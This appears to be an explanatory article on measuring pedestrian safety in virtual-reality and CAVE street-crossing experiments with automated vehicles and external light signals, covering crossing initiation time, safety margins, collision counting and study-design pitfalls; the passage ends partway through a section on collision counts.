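# Measuring pedestrian safety in simulated traffic: collisions, crossing initiation time and lane crossing duration

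## Simulated road crossings and what they record

A pedestrian simulator is a virtual street that people can look along, and usually walk across, while a computer moves the traffic and logs where everyone is. Simulators are used mainly to study street crossing. *Virtually the same?* (Schneider and Bengler, 2020) reviewed 87 studies from the preceding decade and found that about two thirds of the tasks involved crossing. *Development of a virtual reality pedestrian street-crossing task* (Bennett, McGuckian and colleagues) cites figures that put pedestrians at 23% of road deaths worldwide, and points out that pedestrians run a high risk of a crash only while crossing.

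Much of the newer work concerns automated vehicles (AVs). With nobody at the wheel, pedestrians lose the eye contact and hand gestures that now settle who goes first when it is unclear. One proposed replacement is the external human-machine interface (eHMI), a light, text or other signal on the outside of the vehicle that shows people nearby what it is doing or will do. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested a typical eHMI, a band of light around all four sides of the car that pulses slowly when the car is going to yield. People mostly judge what a car will do from its movement and manage well without such signals. Colley and colleagues see a need for them in the few seconds after a car begins to slow, when it could be braking to give way or out of caution or uncertainty.

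### Why not use real traffic

Accident records contain too few crashes to show whether an eHMI makes crossing safer. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives Waymo's driverless taxis 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, only some of which can have involved a pedestrian. Waymo now counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, but Quartz (2026) reports a rate of pedestrian injury crashes 93% below that of human drivers on comparable roads, which leaves too few crashes to expect a visible difference between two designs of light band.

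Staging these encounters on a real road requires driving a car toward a volunteer. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2024), in *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, list the obstacles: working prototypes are expensive, regulations require a test driver on board, and participants may get hurt. An experiment on whether people can tell whether a car will stop has to include some cars that do not, and on a real road a wrong guess could kill someone. A simulator removes that risk and lets the researcher repeat the same approach as often as they like.

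Researchers choose mainly between three set-ups. The most common is the head-mounted display (HMD), a virtual reality headset that shifts the view as the wearer walks. All 31 studies reviewed by Tran and colleagues, published between 2010 and 2020, used one. An HMD needs empty floor space, which was about 7 by 2 metres for Colley and colleagues. A CAVE is a room with the street projected on three to six of its surfaces, so people can walk in it without a full headset, but it is expensive to build and run. A desktop or browser version is cheap and needs no floor space, but it is less immersive, and if participants press a key to cross, researchers can record their decision and its timing but not a walk. In a hybrid set-up, Bennett and colleagues filmed real streets in Sydney and Melbourne with 360-degree cameras at the heights of the average Australian child (1.32 m) and adult (1.71 m), then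 showed the clips in a headset. In any of these set-ups, people may take more risks than they would outside because no car can hurt them.

### One trial, second by second

Lee, Uttley and colleagues used a simple layout in *Investigating Pedestrians' Crossing Behaviour During Car Deceleration Using Wireless Head Mounted Display*. The participant, wearing a headset, stands at the edge of a single lane 3.5 m wide, the UK standard, and presses a button. Two cars, a white one followed by a blue one, then approach from the right at the same speed. The participant either crosses between them or stays at the kerb. The time gap, which Lee and colleagues varied from 1 to 8 s, is the number of seconds between the white car clearing the pedestrian's path and the blue car reaching it.

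The blue car then keeps its speed in half the trials (non-yielding trials). In the other half, it starts to brake 32.5 m before the crossing path and stops 2.5 m short of it (yielding trials).

Suppose that the gap is 4.0 s, that the blue car keeps its speed, and that the participant needs 0.6 s to get going and then walks at 1.4 m/s. With the clock at zero when the gap opens, the log of the trial contains these events:

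| Clock | Event |
|---|---|
| −5.0 s | The trial begins, with the white car approaching |
| 0.0 s | The rear of the white car clears the pedestrian's path and the gap opens |
| 0.6 s | The participant starts to walk and enters the lane |
| 3.1 s | The participant leaves the lane on the far side |
| 4.0 s | The front of the blue car reaches the path and the gap closes |

Nearly everything that researchers report from such a trial is a subtraction between two of these rows.

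- Waiting time runs from the start of the trial to the start of crossing, here 5.6 s.
- Crossing initiation time (CIT) runs from a stated starting event, here the white car clearing the path, to the start of crossing: 0.6 s.
- Lane crossing duration runs from entering the lane to leaving it, including any stop inside it: 3.5 m at 1.4 m/s, or 2.5 s.
- Safety margin is the time left between the pedestrian clearing the vehicle's path (taken here as the far edge of the lane) and the vehicle arriving there: 0.9 s.
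- A virtual collision is contact between the simulated car and the participant's position or body model, as the software defines it. There is none in this trial.

When the second car keeps its speed, three of these quantities fill the gap exactly:

gap = CIT + lane crossing duration + safety margin

4.0 s = 0.6 s + 2.5 s + 0.9 s

The sum works because each interval begins when the previous one ends, so it depends on where participants stand. If a participant starts half a metre back from the lane, walking up to it takes another 0.36 s, which is part of neither CIT nor lane crossing duration. Some researchers don't use the start of walking. *Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions* (2023) uses the moment of entry into the vehicle's lane, because the lane marking defines it clearly, whereas the moment a person decides to cross is harder to measure.

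For a known gap, any two of the terms determine the third. If an eHMI gets people moving 0.3 s sooner and they walk at the same speed, the safety margin also grows by 0.3 s, so a paper that reports both improvements has only one finding. Walking speed matters just as much. The example's 1.4 m/s is fairly slow. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) gives 1.58 m/s for people crossing real streets and 1.68 m/s for its own participants in virtual reality. At those speeds, the same trial would leave a margin of about 1.2 or 1.3 s.

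In *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2023) tested 60 participants in a CAVE with a 3.5 m lane and gaps of 2 to 5 s. Participants started crossing sooner when the gap they had accepted was shorter. Those who let a gap pass have no crossing initiation time (CIT) for that trial, so an average CIT covers only those who crossed. Researchers therefore report it alongside gap acceptance, the share of offered gaps in which people choose to cross.

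### When the remainder is negative

A participant who hesitates for 2.4 s in the same 4.0 s gap has a margin of 4.0 − 2.4 − 2.5 = −0.9 s. The blue car arrives while they are still in the lane and hits them, unless they hurry or the car brakes. The programmer decides whether the car brakes. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a headset study of eHMIs, left out emergency braking so that any collision could be traced to the design being tested.

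A negative margin does not always mean a collision, though, because a car is narrower than its lane. The cars in the experiment by Tian and colleagues were 1.95 m wide and drove down the middle of the lane, leaving almost 0.8 m free on either side. Someone who starts after 1.8 s has a margin of −0.3 s, but has walked about 3.1 m by the time the car arrives and is past its far side. The participant who waited 2.4 s has walked only 2.2 m and is directly in front of it. Lobjois, Benguigui and Cavallo (2013), in *The Effects of Age and Traffic Density on Street-Crossing Behavior*, use the term "close call" for cases where the car passes while the pedestrian is still on the road but does not hit them.

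Collisions are rare even in simulated traffic, where they do no harm. Lobjois and colleagues gave 67 people 98 trials each, more than 6,500 in all, and recorded seven collisions, none of them in the youngest group. Researchers therefore rely heavily on time measures. The safety margin is a surrogate safety measure, which uses near misses in place of crashes.

### Where the measures came from

The measures predate external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs). They come from research on elderly pedestrians, who are disproportionately likely to be killed on the roads. In France in 2004, people over 65 made up less than 15% of the population but 51% of the pedestrians killed. Researchers wanted to know whether older people were choosing worse gaps in traffic, walking too slowly for the gaps they chose, or both.

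Lobjois and Cavallo (2007), in *Age-related differences in street-crossing decisions*, began with an estimation task, in which participants judged whether they could cross but did not walk. When they had no time constraint, young participants required the same time gap at every car speed. Older participants accepted shorter time gaps as speed rose, probably because they judged partly by distance. A 4 s gap is 44 m long at 40 km/h and 67 m long at 60 km/h, so the faster car seems to leave more room if one judges by distance.

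A judgement made standing still may not predict how people cross, and it doesn't measure how they walk. Cavallo, Lobjois and colleagues, in *Elderly Pedestrians' Visual Timing Strategies in a Simulated Street-Crossing Situation*, therefore marked out a strip of road 4.2 m wide in front of three screens and tracked 78 people as they crossed it, using a cable attached to the waist. They calculated initiation time, crossing time and safety margin for every accepted gap, with the definitions that the Leeds group later used, and counted a crossing as unsafe if the margin was under 1.5 s. The share of unsafe crossings rose from 29.9% at 40 km/h to 51.1% at 60 km/h, and the rise came from the older groups.

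Unlike the pedestrian in the worked example, their participants set off about a second before the first car had finished passing, so the average initiation time was negative (−1.17 s at 40 km/h and −0.94 s at 60 km/h). The sum still holds with a negative initiation time, but an early starter takes a step or two while the first car is still passing, which lengthens the crossing time without adding any danger from the second car. Lobjois and colleagues later dealt with this by measuring exposure time, the sum of initiation time and crossing time, which runs from when the first car clears the path to when the pedestrian reaches the far kerb. In their study, participants in their seventies took longer to cross than those in their twenties (4.65 s against 4.18 s), but the two groups' exposure times did not differ significantly.

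*The effects of aging on street-crossing behavior* (Lobjois and Cavallo, 2009) compared walking with the earlier estimates, which participants had made by pressing a button. Older adults chose longer gaps and started sooner than younger ones, which partly made up for their slower crossing, but they still accepted shorter gaps when the cars were faster. Young adults left smaller safety margins on foot than in the estimation task and missed fewer usable gaps, behavior that the button presses had not captured.

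The ageing studies used this design to compare different pedestrians. Lee and colleagues adapted part of it into a method for testing eHMIs, in which the car varies instead. They argued that a better eHMI should shorten initiation time, because people would understand the car sooner, and increase the safety margin. Their cars carried no eHMI, so the results are a baseline. In the yielding trials, 51% of crossings came before the blue car began to brake, 18% while it was braking and 31% after it had stopped. These percentages are rough because the study had 14 participants, but they suggest that an eHMI has the most room to shorten initiation times among people who now wait for the car to stop completely.

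The change of purpose complicated the measurement. In the ageing studies the cars never yielded, so every gap had a fixed end. A yielding car lengthens the gap, and if it stops short of the crossing path the gap never closes, so the simple sum no longer applies. Researchers have therefore timed crossings from other events, and some measure CIT from the moment the vehicle stops. Colley and colleagues recorded the time before pedestrians entered the street, on a road where the yielding AV appeared only after 18 s of other traffic. Across walkers, drivers and cyclists, the light band raised the average feeling of safety from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to +3, but it had no significant effect on how long pedestrians took to enter the street. The band may not have changed when they crossed, or a gain of a few tenths of a second may have been too small to detect in an average wait of 13 to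 18 s.

Studies can use the same name for different measures. Tran and colleagues found one study that measured "crossing time" from when the AV started braking until the pedestrian reached the opposite pavement, and another that started timing when the pedestrian set off.

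## Designing the crossing task

Researchers designing a crossing task must decide what the approaching car will do, how much time it leaves for crossing, when its signal comes on and how participants give their answer. These choices determine which measures the trial can produce. A careless choice can also create a difference between conditions that is unrelated to pedestrians' behavior.

### What the approaching car does

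The simplest simulated car to program is one that always yields. Deb, Strawderman and Carruth (2018) used one in *Investigating Pedestrian Suggestions for External Features on Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, a virtual reality experiment in which crossing was never dangerous. With this design, researchers can measure how soon people set off in front of different eHMIs, but they can't measure a safety margin, because the car never reaches the crossing path. The collision count is also zero for every eHMI, and an early start always looks like an improvement. A participant who has noticed that every car stops can get the best score by walking out without looking, so researchers can't tell whether an eHMI informs people or makes them careless.

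Adding cars that drive on, as Lee and colleagues did in half their trials, means that waiting is sometimes the right choice. Researchers can then count two kinds of error: stepping out in front of a car that won't stop, and standing still for one that will. The proportion of cars that drive on affects how much a signal helps. If it is half, participants can only guess what a car will do until it slows, so a signal is about as useful as it can be. The same signal would probably help less on a road where nearly every AV stops for pedestrians.

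A car can also react to the participant. In *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions*, Jayaraman, Tilbury and colleagues programmed three driving styles, all meant to stop for a pedestrian in the car's own lane. The defensive car reacted from 50 m away and braked at up to 3 m/s², while the aggressive one reacted from 10 m and braked at up to 8 m/s². All the cars approached at 15.6 m/s (35 mph). Stopping from that speed at 8 m/s² takes about 15 m, so an aggressive car that first reacts at 10 m can't stop in time. Calculating the stopping distance when writing such rules helps avoid cars that are meant to yield but hit the participant.

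Alternatively, a second participant can drive the car. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Who goes first?*, linked the CAVE at Leeds to a driving simulator with a moving cab and tested 32 pairs of one driver and one pedestrian. The two never met, and the driver saw the pedestrian as a cluster of pink spheres that followed markers on the body. The pedestrian waited behind a bus stop, unable to see cars in the near lane, until a tone sounded, then stepped up to the kerb and crossed if it felt safe. The software played the tone when the car was 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 s away. Half the crossings were zebra crossings, where British drivers should give way.

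At zebra crossings, every pedestrian went first when the gap was 5 s or more. Without the markings, the probability of going first was only just above 0.8 at 7 s. None of the 1,279 trials ended in a collision, but in just under 1% of them the driver had to brake hard or swerve. A human driver makes up for a pedestrian's mistake, so the absence of collisions reflects both people's behaviour and is a poor measure of how carefully the pedestrians chose.

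The gap also becomes a starting value that the driver can change. The drivers averaged 13.5 m/s elsewhere on the road and 8.6 m/s during the encounters, so many of the gaps lasted longer than planned. This may be why CIT ran the opposite way from the experiment by Tian and colleagues, where cars never yielded and people started sooner in shorter gaps. With human drivers, CIT fell by about 0.15 s for every extra second of gap. Faced with a short gap, a pedestrian could hold back until the driver slowed down, so a long CIT there probably includes time spent checking whether the driver would give way. (The Leeds group timed it from the tone, so it also includes the walk to the kerb.)

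### Speeds and gaps

Most researchers use a programmed car and vary its speed and time gap. In a recent example, *Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Almeida, Pereira and colleagues at the University of Minho in Portugal tested 41 people aged 23 to 48 in a headset. A conventional car followed by an autonomous vehicle (AV) approached from the left in a lane about 3 m wide, and participants pressed a button when they judged it safe to cross between them. The vehicles drove at 35, 40, 45 or 50 km/h with a gap of 2, 3 or 4 s. The AV stopped in half the trials and showed a light band in half, steady if it was going to stop and flashing if it was not. Each participant saw all 48 combinations three times, for 144 trials per person and 5,904 in all.

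A gap's length is the car's speed multiplied by the gap's duration, so an experiment that varies speed can hold only one of the two constant. Almeida and colleagues held duration constant. A 3 s gap was therefore 29 m long at 35 km/h and 42 m long at 50 km/h, and the faster car was farther away when people had to decide. If length is held constant instead, the faster car leaves less time to cross. Either choice is defensible, but a finding that people crossed more often in front of faster cars would mean something different in each design.

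Braking has the same problem. In the yielding trials, the AV always began to slow 25 m from the pedestrian and stopped 5 m short of the crosswalk. To stop within a fixed distance *d*, a car at speed *v* has to brake at *v*²/2*d*, so the deceleration rose from 2.4 m/s² at 35 km/h to 4.8 m/s² at 50 km/h, close to hard braking. The faster cars also stopped sooner, leaving participants about half a second less to cross before the car had stopped. Depending on the gap and the eHMI, they crossed before the stop in 96% to 99% of trials at 35 km/h and in 85% to 93% at 50 km/h, a drop partly due to the earlier stop.

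The gaps should range from one that almost everybody refuses to one that almost everybody accepts. *Ranking Crossing Scenario Complexity for eHMIs Testing* (2023) used three ranges: 2 to 5 s for dense traffic, 5.5 to 7 s for gaps that people have to weigh up, and 7.5 to 10 s for gaps that most pedestrians would accept. The dense range included a 5 s gap to give people who refused everything shorter a chance to cross. In the Minho study, when the AV did not yield, participants accepted 7% of the 2 s gaps, 35% of the 3 s gaps and 69% of the 4 s gaps. The 2 s gaps are useful for studying refusals, but the 984 trials that used them produced only 68 crossings from which to calculate a CIT or a safety margin. Six of the 41 participants never crossed in front of a non-yielding AV, so the safety margins come from the bolder participants.

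### When the signal comes on

The light band came on when the AV was 35 m from the pedestrian. Almeida and colleagues chose a fixed distance so that people wouldn't respond before the first car had passed. But at a constant speed, the AV reaches the 35 m point at a different moment in each combination of speed and gap. This table gives the time in seconds from the gap opening to the band coming on. A minus sign means the band was already on when the gap opened.

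| Time gap | 35 km/h | 40 km/h | 45 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | −1.60 | −1.15 | −0.80 | −0.52 |
| 3 s | −0.60 | −0.15 | +0.20 | +0.48 |
| 4 s | +0.40 | +0.85 | +1.20 | +1.48 |

When the AV did not yield, participants who crossed pressed the button on average 0.1 to 0.5 s after the gap opened. In the 4 s gaps, most of them had therefore decided before the band came on or just as it did. They had seen hardly any of the signal by then, so they were not ignoring it.

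The effect is clearest for the 3 s gaps. At 35 km/h, participants accepted 37% of them with the band off and 23% with it flashing. At 40 km/h, they accepted 40% and 28%. At 45 and 50 km/h, where the band came on after the gap had opened, the difference was at most about 2 percentage points. Almeida and colleagues attribute this to the timing of the signal, but their statistical model has a single eHMI effect, which averages the trials in which people could see the signal in time with those in which they couldn't.

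The timing also distorts the effect of speed. Participants crossed more often in front of faster cars, but much of this apparent effect seems to come from the flashing band, which deterred people at low speeds and came on too late to deter them at high speeds. With the band on, acceptance rose from 30% at 35 km/h to 38% at 50 km/h, while with the band off it rose only from 38% to 41%. Almeida and colleagues instead explain the effect mainly by the faster cars' greater distance.

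In the yielding trials everybody crossed eventually, and the steady band shortened CIT by 0.50 s on average. This is the study's best evidence that an eHMI can help, but the average depends on the mix of gaps. The band came on later in longer gaps, and the saving fell from about 0.8 s in the 2 s gaps to 0.5 s in the 3 s gaps and 0.2 s in the 4 s gaps. With only 4 s gaps, the average saving from the same eHMI would have been less than half as large.

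The flashing band reduced the number of people who crossed, but those who did cross did not start any later. The paper's abstract reports that participants delayed crossing when the AV signalled that it would not yield, but the difference in CIT in those trials was 0.009 s, far from significant. The paper also reports that CIT was longest in the 3 s gaps, but that peak comes from the yielding trials, which make up almost three quarters of the data in the model. When the AV did not yield, CIT rose with the gap, from an average of about 0.2 s to 0.4 s.

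Researchers can avoid most of this by switching the eHMI on at a fixed time relative to the gap opening. If they need to switch it on at a fixed distance, because a real AV would work that way, they can at least choose speeds and gaps that make the signal visible in every trial or in none.

### Button, step or walk

Instead of pressing a button, participants can hold a controller trigger for as long as crossing feels unsafe, which records how the feeling changes while the car approaches. A single step forward captures the start of movement. The safety margin includes the effects of age, hesitation or a late sprint only if participants walk across the road.

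Kooijman, Happee and de Winter (2019), in *How Do eHMIs Affect Pedestrians' Crossing Behavior?*, had 24 people wear a headset and a motion-tracking suit and cross whenever they felt safe. This recorded their walking velocity continuously, which can reveal people who set off and then hesitate. But participants need room to walk. Schneider, Ratter and Bengler (2019), in *Pedestrian Behavior in Virtual Reality*, had a tracked area of about 4.5 by 4.5 m for a lane 3.5 m wide. That left only about a metre in total for setting off and stopping, so they analysed only the middle part of the lane, which was as wide as the car.

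Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that the button makes their study less realistic, but defend it by citing Soares, Pereira and colleagues (2024), who compared walking with a stationary response in a CAVE and found that the type of response had no significant effect on crossing decisions. That study had 30 people in each group, which may be too few to detect a moderate difference, and Lobjois and Cavallo found that young adults left smaller margins on foot than their button presses implied. Even if decisions are similar, that would justify using a button only to study decisions, not to calculate margins or collisions, which depend on how people walk.

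To obtain those measures, Almeida and colleagues simulated the walking by computer. After each press, the computer assumed a constant walking speed that depended on the car's speed: 1.38 m/s at 35 km/h, 1.51 at 40, 1.69 at 45 and 1.82 at 50. These figures are averages from the group's earlier CAVE experiment, in which people walked faster in front of faster cars. Crossing the full 3 m lane takes 0.5 s longer at the lowest walking speed than at the highest.

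The safety margin in this study starts when the pedestrian has cleared the width of the car, which is a little less than the whole lane. In the published averages for 35 km/h with a 4 s gap and the band off, the mean CIT was 0.37 s and the mean margin 1.96 s, which leaves 1.67 s for walking, or 2.3 m at 1.38 m/s. The other combinations give almost exactly the same distance. This distance can be used to compare the margin that the assigned speeds add on their own with the effect of car speed in the statistical model.

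| Car speed | Assigned walking speed | Time to walk 2.3 m | Margin added by walking speed alone | Margin added according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 km/h | 1.38 m/s | 1.67 s | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| 40 km/h | 1.51 m/s | 1.52 s | 0.14 s | 0.13 s |
| 45 km/h | 1.69 m/s | 1.36 s | 0.31 s | 0.26 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.82 m/s | 1.26 s | 0.40 s | 0.38 s |

The larger margins at 50 km/h are due entirely to the assigned speeds. Participants could change only when they pressed the button, so once the gap and the car's speed are known, the margin adds no information beyond CIT. The eHMI had no effect on either measure in the non-yielding trials.

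The same arithmetic affects the collisions. There were 13 in 1,096 crossings in front of non-yielding AVs, 11 of them in the 2 s gaps. In these gaps, participants had to press the button within 0.33 s at 35 km/h, or 0.74 s at 50 km/h, or the computer would walk them into the car. The paper's text describes the risk as rising with speed, but its model's estimates fall with speed, as expected from these time limits, though none of the differences is significant. Most collisions happened because someone accepted a very short gap and pressed the button a few tenths of a second too late.

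### Why the CAVE experiment gave the opposite result

In the earlier experiment, reported in *Analysis of the Interaction between Humans and Autonomous Vehicles* (Almeida, Sousa and colleagues, 2024), participants walked across the virtual street. Compared with 35 km/h, the safety margin was 0.48 s shorter when cars travelled at 40 km/h, 0.83 s shorter at 45 km/h and 1.10 s shorter at 50 km/h. In the headset study, the margin grew as the cars got faster. Almeida and colleagues attributed the difference to the assigned walking speeds.

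That explains why the margin grew in the headset study, but not why it had shrunk in the CAVE. People in the CAVE also walked faster in front of faster cars, by 0.28 m/s between 35 and 50 km/h, but still had over a second less to spare. They must have had less time to cross or started later. A fixed distance between the cars would produce this pattern. A 45 m gap, for instance, lasts 4.6 s at 35 km/h and 3.2 s at 50 km/h, and walking faster would make up only part of the difference. A fixed distance would also fit the steep fall in acceptance as speed rose and the lack of a time gap term in the model for the CAVE data. This remains a conjecture, because the newer paper describes its conditions as mirroring those of the earlier one.

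Age also had a smaller effect in the headset study. Each additional year reduced the safety margin by 0.04 s in the CAVE, or 0.8 s over twenty years, but by only 0.01 s with the headset and button. When everyone is assigned the same walking speed, older participants no longer cross more slowly, so most of the age effect would have to disappear.

Participants in the two studies also responded to the eHMI in opposite ways. Those in the CAVE were slightly more likely to cross when the AV signalled that it would not stop, while those in the headset study were less likely to. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the newer simulation was more realistic and made people more attentive. But they had also changed the display, the response method and the colour of the light band, and the CAVE study included a reward, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. To test whether a headset and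 a CAVE produce the same results, a researcher has to change only the equipment.

### Instructions, feedback and payment

Participants in a simulator have nowhere they need to go, so the researcher has to give them a reason to cross, and that reason affects how much risk they take. Kalantari and colleagues told both members of each pair to imagine they were late for an important meeting but wanted to stay safe. Jayaraman and colleagues had people carry balls from one side of the road to the other, which made them cross six times per driving style without being told to cross. Almeida and colleagues asked participants to act naturally but also to try to cross between the two cars, which may have encouraged some people to take gaps they would normally let pass.

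The surroundings in a scenario can also put pressure on participants. In *Ranking Crossing Scenario Complexity for eHMIs Testing*, participants reported feeling rushed by rain and darkness or by other people at a bus stop. One said that the traffic at a junction with blind corners would never be clearly visible, so they would have to take a chance. Conditions that differ in such details may also differ in how urgent the crossing feels.

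Schneider and colleagues measured how far incentives alone can shift the results. They told all 36 participants to cross safely but as fast as possible. Half of them played a game in which they earned a coin worth 15 points for each crossing, and lost 40 points for a collision and one point for every five seconds. The points had no monetary value. The players accepted gaps 0.57 s shorter than the control group did, and although they walked about 0.4 m/s faster, their safety margins were 0.23 s smaller. The rules favoured patience, because waiting another five seconds lost a player only a fortieth of the points that a collision did. The players hurried anyway, probably because of the visible timer and the game setting. The difference in walking speed between the two groups is larger than the one Almeida and colleagues found in the CAVE between trials with the slowest and fastest cars.

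Incentives do not always reduce safety margins. In the CAVE experiment, participants crossed more often in the rewarded block of trials, walked 0.08 m/s faster and had safety margins 0.27 s larger. But the rewarded block appears to have come second, so practice may explain some of these differences.

Payment raises a further problem if it depends on the outcome under study. Jayaraman and colleagues tied a bonus to how quickly participants finished and how far they stayed from the cars. The bonus gave participants something to lose, which a simulator otherwise lacks, but the distances they kept reflect how much it rewarded safety relative to speed. A flat fee, such as the £20 that Kalantari and colleagues paid, or no payment at all, as at Minho, avoids this problem but gives participants little reason to fear a collision.

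Collision feedback is a milder form of penalty. At Minho, participants heard a crash and saw a message if they crossed too late, and saw a positive message if they got across. The researchers also occasionally sent a car through at far above normal city speeds to discourage careless button pressing. Such feedback deters participants but also teaches them, since someone who gets a positive message after a margin of 0.2 s learns that 0.2 s is enough. If the aim is to study untrained behavior, it is better to limit comments on successful crossings to the practice session or leave them out.

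### Practice and repetition

Repeated trials give more data from each person, but they can also change how that person behaves. Almeida and colleagues explained both light signals beforehand and let people practise, then ran three blocks of about ten minutes each. They found no significant change between blocks in gap acceptance, safety margin or CIT. This is reassuring about the main trials, although much of the learning could have happened during practice. Because the signals were explained beforehand, the 0.50 s saving applies to people who already knew what the steady light meant. Someone seeing the car for the first time might save less time or misread the light.

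Running more trials per participant cannot substitute for recruiting more participants, because people differ consistently in the gaps they accept. In the Minho model of gap acceptance, these stable individual differences account for 73% of the variation that the experimental conditions and background factors do not explain. If a participant never crosses in front of a moving car, their hundredth trial adds almost no information.

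### What to fix in writing first

Most of the problems above are visible on paper before anyone collects data. A written plan should settle at least the following:

- The rule that the car follows, including where it starts to brake, how hard, and whether it reacts to the participant.
- The share of trials in which it yields, and what participants know about that share.
- What stays constant when speed changes: the gap in seconds or in metres, and the stopping distance or the deceleration.
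- The moment the eHMI comes on, in seconds from the opening of the gap, for every combination of speed and gap.
- The events that start and end each time measure, and what happens to a response that comes too early. At Minho, a premature press triggered a warning, so CIT could never be negative.
- The source of the walking speed, if participants don't walk.
- The exact wording of the instructions, and every sound, message, point and payment.
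- The treatment of people who never cross and of trials that end in a collision.

It also helps to run the finished program with a simulated pedestrian that starts 0.4 s after every gap opens, ignores the eHMI and otherwise follows the software's rules for participants. Any difference in its results between conditions comes from the design. In the Minho set-up, its safety margin would be 0.4 s longer at 50 km/h than at 35 km/h.

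## Counting collisions

The number of virtual collisions depends on rules that the programmer chooses, even though recording one seems as simple as checking whether the car touched the pedestrian. Collisions are also usually so rare that chance alone can produce a large difference between two conditions. *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues, 2024) reported strong statistical evidence that an eHMI reduces collisions, but both problems affect that result.

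In their main experiment, 24 people in Germany wore a headset and crossed a two-lane virtual street on three days within a week. They crossed four times a day, in traffic that was either fully automated or mixed with manually driven cars, making 12 crossings per person and 288 in all. In half of the crossings, the AVs had an eHMI, a cyan light bar on the bumper that pulsed when the AV was going to yield.

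The cars drove at 50 km/h. They braked if the participant had waited on the pavement for at least 20 s, stood right at the kerb, or was already on the road and the car had detected them. If the participant stepped out suddenly, the car braked hard, and if it still hit them, the software added one to their collision count.

### Deciding what counts as a collision

To detect contact, the software needs a shape for the participant's body. A headset tracks only the head's position, so the programmer can treat the person as a point or as an upright cylinder centred on that position. With extra trackers, the software can use a body model with moving limbs. A car 1.95 m wide can hit a point only inside a strip 1.95 m wide, but it can hit a cylinder half a metre across inside a strip 2.45 m wide. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s spends 1.4 s in the first strip and 1.75 s in the second. If cars arrive at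 random moments, the software will therefore count about a quarter more collisions with the cylinder than with the point for the same walking.

Emergency braking affects the collision count more. Suppose a participant, treated as a point, steps into a 3.5 m lane and keeps walking at 1.4 m/s while a car about 1.9 m wide drives down the middle at 50 km/h. If the car never brakes, its front hits participants who step out when it is between about 8 and 27 m away. If it brakes at 8 m/s² from the moment they enter the lane, it stops within about 12 m and hits only those who step out when it is between about 6.5 and 12 m away. Braking therefore shrinks the range of dangerous distances by about 70%, even though the participants behave the same way.

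If simulated cars brake for pedestrians, the number of collisions depends partly on how the cars brake. Logging every emergency stop as well helps, because each one marks a mistake that the software corrected. In the linked simulators at Leeds, there were no collisions, but the drivers' hard braking and swerving revealed about a dozen conflicts.

Contact with the side of the car needs its own counting rule because it differs from being run over. A participant who steps out when the non-braking car is 3 to 8 m away walks into its side, and one who starts crossing carelessly may brush against a car that has already stopped. If the log includes the car's speed and the point of contact, the researcher can separate these cases later.

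The software also has to group contacts that belong to the same encounter. A car 4.5 m long takes about a third of a second to pass a given point at 50 km/h. Colley and colleagues logged positions 50 times a second, and a program that checked for overlap at that rate would detect it 16 times in a single collision. Even if the program counts only the start of each contact, a participant who stays in the road can touch the same car again or the next one. Ending the trial at the first contact prevents repeat counts. Otherwise, the researcher needs a rule for merging contacts, such as counting at most one per crossing.

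### Trials, crossings or people

A collision rate also depends on whether collisions are divided by crossings or by trials. In the headset study at Minho, the 13 collisions were 1.2% of the 1,096 crossings in front of AVs that didn't yield, but only 0.4% of the 2,952 trials with such AVs, because people stayed at the kerb in most of those trials.

Choosing between collisions per trial and collisions per crossing can change the conclusion about an eHMI. Suppose that without any signal, people cross in 80 of 200 trials and 8 of them collide. With a warning light, they cross in 40 of 200 trials and 4 collide. The rate per trial falls from 4% to 2% because fewer people cross, but the rate per crossing stays at 10% because those who do cross are just as likely to collide. The rate per crossing can even rise when a warning works, because the warning mostly deters cautious people and the remaining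 crossings are made by bolder ones. Reporting the numbers of trials, crossings and collisions lets readers calculate both rates.

The share of participants with at least one collision also matters because it shows how widely the collisions were spread. Ten collisions spread over ten participants suggest a danger that many pedestrians would face, but a single participant who has all ten may only be treating the experiment as a game.

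### What to do with the timing of collision trials

If researchers leave collision trials out of the timing measures because the crossing was never completed, they remove the most dangerous cases, and they remove more of them from the more dangerous condition.

In the 4.0 s gap from the worked example, a car that doesn't brake hits anyone who starts more than about 2.05 s after the gap opens and keeps walking at 1.4 m/s. If ten people start after 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.4 s, the last two collide. If an eHMI gets each of them moving 0.4 s sooner, nobody collides.

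| | Without eHMI | With eHMI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean crossing initiation time, all trials | 1.34 s | 0.94 s | 0.40 s |
| Mean crossing initiation time, collisions left out | 1.10 s | 0.94 s | 0.16 s |
| Mean safety margin, all trials | 0.16 s | 0.56 s | 0.40 s |
| Mean safety margin, collisions left out | 0.40 s | 0.56 s | 0.16 s |

Leaving out two trials hides more than half of the eHMI's benefit. If the eHMI had had a weaker effect and starting times had varied more, leaving out the same two trials could have hidden the entire benefit.

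Researchers rarely need to discard a trial because it ended in a collision. The crossing initiation time is complete before the car arrives, so it is still usable. The safety margin is negative, and the researcher can estimate it from the person's walking speed up to the contact. Only the lane crossing duration is incomplete, because the log records how long the person had been in the lane but not how long they would have taken to leave it. A paper should state how many collision trials each condition contained and how the analysis treated them.

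### Fourteen collisions against nineteen

Colley and colleagues reported an average of 0.10 collisions per crossing with the eHMI and 0.13 without it. With 144 crossings in each condition, that is 14 collisions with the eHMI and 19 without it.

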